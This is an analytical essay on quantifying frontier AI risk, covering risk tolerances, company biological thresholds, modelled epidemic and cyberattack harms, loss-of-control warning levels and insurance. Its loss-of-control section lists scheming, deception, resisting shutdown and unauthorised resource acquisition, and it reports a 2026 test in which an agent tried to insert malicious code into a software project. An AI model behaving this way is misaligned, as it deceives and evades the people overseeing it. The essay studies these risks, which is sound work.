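In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Siméon Campos and colleagues want developers to start from the amount of risk that society will accept, which they call the risk tolerance. They would ideally express it as a probability and a severity per year, such as a 1% annual chance of $1 billion in damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they would describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example by capping at 10% a year the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

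A developer then turns the tolerance into two thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other is for a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. If the developer can't achieve that, it must pause development.

The thresholds depend on each other, as a simple model shows. Let $N$ be the number of attempts a year to cause some disaster with a model, $f$ the chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt, and $s$ the chance that an attempt then succeeds. The expected number of disasters a year is

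$$R = N \times f \times s$$

With 10 attempts a year, a 0.20 chance that safeguards fail and a 0.01 chance of success, $R$ is 0.02, or one disaster in 50 years. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 0.05 while better safeguards cut their chance of failure to 0.02, $R$ falls to 0.01, so the risk halves even though the chance of success is five times higher.

If society's tolerance is $T$, the highest acceptable failure rate is

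$$f_{\max} = \frac{T}{N \times s}$$

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Highest acceptable failure rate, for $T = 0.02$ and $N = 10$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |

A developer can work this out before it trains a model, then measure the model's abilities to find out how good the safeguards need to be. But nobody has good data on $N$ or $s$. Attackers can also switch to an open model if one offers the same help without safeguards. In that case $f$ is effectively 1, and with $s$ at 0.05 the expected number of disasters rises to 0.5 a year, whatever the first developer does.

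Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. A developer still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

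### The thresholds companies use

What companies publish instead are descriptions of dangerous abilities. The table gives the first major biological threshold in the 2025 policies of three developers.

| Developer | What the model would have to do | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic technical background |
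| Anthropic | Significantly help people to make or obtain such weapons, and to use them | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Google DeepMind | Give help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Groups with low to medium resources |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern much the same kind of person, but OpenAI's compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so OpenAI can't argue that its model adds little because other models already offer the same help. Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a measure of risk, since it refers to expected harm, but it contains no number.

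Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave room for judgement, so two companies could get identical test results and reach different conclusions about whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is more precise, at twice the earlier rate of progress, but it was still unclear for months whether the company had reached it. The threshold also measures the speed of research, and nobody has calculated how much doubling that speed adds to the chance of catastrophe.

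### From a biological threshold to expected deaths

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, tried to make that kind of calculation for biology. His model covers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, so it leaves out states and larger terrorist organisations. It has six inputs:

$$P(\text{epidemic}) \approx E \sum_i A_i L_i O_i R_i$$

For each group $i$, $A$ is the number of people, $L$ the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, $O$ the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the attack, and $R$ the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%. The sixth input is the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

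He compares the present with a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds and there are no new safeguards. In that future, a trial has shown that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and a panel of security experts has rated the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory.

| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus | Would try in a given year |
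|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3 per million |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

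Willingness matters as much as ability in this model, and no test of an AI system can measure it. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Righetti thinks the two could easily rise together, since more people may be willing to attempt an attack that looks easier.

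Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is close to Righetti's result. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been. Individual estimates also varied widely. Uncertainty grew as the estimates moved further from laboratory work, from a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people to about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

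With that much uncertainty, the choice between median and mean matters. Righetti estimates that AI would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both figures are medians, and his 90% range for the higher one runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, the mean is roughly four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should normally use the mean.

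Righetti concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His comparison is a little loose, because his 12,000 extra deaths a year are an average over many years with no epidemic and a few with millions of deaths, but such an epidemic would easily meet the definition. Active Site detected no benefit from AI in its trial, so there is no evidence that the models of mid-2025 had crossed his laboratory threshold.

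### From hacking benchmarks to money lost

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, link test scores to harm more directly. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, starting each time from the damage that attackers would do without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the starting point is

$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attacks} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year}$$

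where 0.064 is the chance that an attack succeeds and $0.8 million is the average cost when it does.

Nine security experts then estimated how these inputs would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each had to give dozens of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used human experts only for this scenario. For the other eight, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists.

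The two methods gave very different results for ransomware, the only scenario where they can be compared. The simulated experts roughly agreed with the people about the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, but they expected much smaller changes in the number of attackers and the damage. The people's estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' own 90% range for ransomware losses was also wide, from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

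In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI raised the expected damage. In the other two, it appeared to lower the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the very large losses. No single input accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on one input, such as the number of attackers, would not reduce it much.

The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leaves out defenders' own use of AI, so it estimates how much AI could help criminals if nobody responded. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but argue that publishing them is still useful because experts can then see which input they disagree about.

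### Warning levels for loss of control

For loss of control there is no comparable model. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use a method from military intelligence instead. During the Cold War, analysts listed events that might precede an attack, such as troop movements, and watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for in AI:

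- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to obey
- manipulation of vulnerable people or poorly supervised systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but is not the one its developers intended
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

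They then define six levels of warning.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No such behaviour anywhere |
| 1, low | Behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents across different uses; two or more behaviours in one system; signs that they are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
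| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is widespread; or a system has pursued its own goals with cascading effects |

The upper levels depend largely on incidents in real use, so they lag. Level 5 describes a catastrophe already under way. Levels 3 and 4 include some criteria that a laboratory test could meet, but they differ from Level 2 mainly in that more has gone wrong outside the laboratory. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues partly concede this, writing that companies may already have deployed the systems at scale by Level 4, and that at critical levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

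The levels can also rise with use alone, since more agents cause more incidents even if each one is as safe as before.

The incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test of the scale. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put them at Level 2, because they had affected real systems and all involved acquiring resources without permission. But it found three of the seven behaviours in the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a software project during AISI's test. The scale lists two behaviours in one system as a criterion for Level 3 and three in one case as a criterion for Level 4.

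Level 2 is defensible if a case must meet most of a level's criteria, but the scale doesn't specify how many it must meet. A government could reasonably have rated the same case "medium" or "severe". This ambiguity matters little if the levels only help people discuss an incident, but it would matter a lot if each level triggered a particular response.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

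The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. There is no comparable record or established theory for an AI catastrophe, so its probability is mostly personal judgement expressed as a number. They also doubt that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions will do well on very rare events. If the true risk is 0.01%, a forecaster who always answers 1% gets almost the same Brier score as one who always answers 0.01%, although 1% is a hundred times too high.

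Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development that only a high risk estimate could justify. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé's case for resilience fits this advice. Backups and faster software repairs are useful against ordinary criminals as well as AI, and they may help in a disaster nobody predicted. But resilience helps less against a permanent loss of control, because there may be no chance to recover.

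One reply is that governments have to judge probabilities even if they don't state them. A government that rejects a precaution has in effect decided that the risk is too low to justify the cost. It can make that judgement explicit by asking how high the risk would have to be to justify the precaution.

Righetti uses a value of $8.75 million per life, so 100,000 deaths in an epidemic would be equivalent to a loss of $875 billion. A precaution that made such an epidemic two-thirds less likely would reduce the expected loss from these deaths by two-thirds.

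| Annual cost of the precaution | Worth buying if the annual risk is above |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.0017% |
| $1 billion | 0.17% |
| $10 billion | 1.7% |

The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave figures between 0.005% and 1%. All of them should support the $10 million precaution, and none should support the $10 billion one unless they expect a much deadlier epidemic. Their forecasts lead to different decisions only for the $1 billion precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive measures, because even a very unreliable probability can be good enough for deciding on a cheap one.

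Insurers have long had to price terrorism coverage without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because terrorists change their plans, so insurers imagine specific attacks, such as a truck bomb in a financial district, and calculate what each would cost them. Carpenter has proposed pricing hypothetical AI disasters in the same way.

This method can make the probability less important. For example, an insurer that covers an AI disaster costing $10 billion might set aside the full amount. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to charge $500 million a year plus the expected loss, which is $10 million if the annual risk is 0.1% and $100 million if it is 1%. The total price is then $510 million or $600 million, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk changes the price by only 18%. In practice,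 the same capital would back many policies, so each would be cheaper and its price would depend more on the probability.

Premiums would also give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, if insurers charged less to those that did well in tests. They would work best for disasters of moderate size, because a flaw in a popular model could affect customers everywhere at once, and insurers may not have enough capital to pay them all. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. Cover for the worst AI disasters would probably need similar support, and premiums would then leave out the part of the risk that taxpayers carry.
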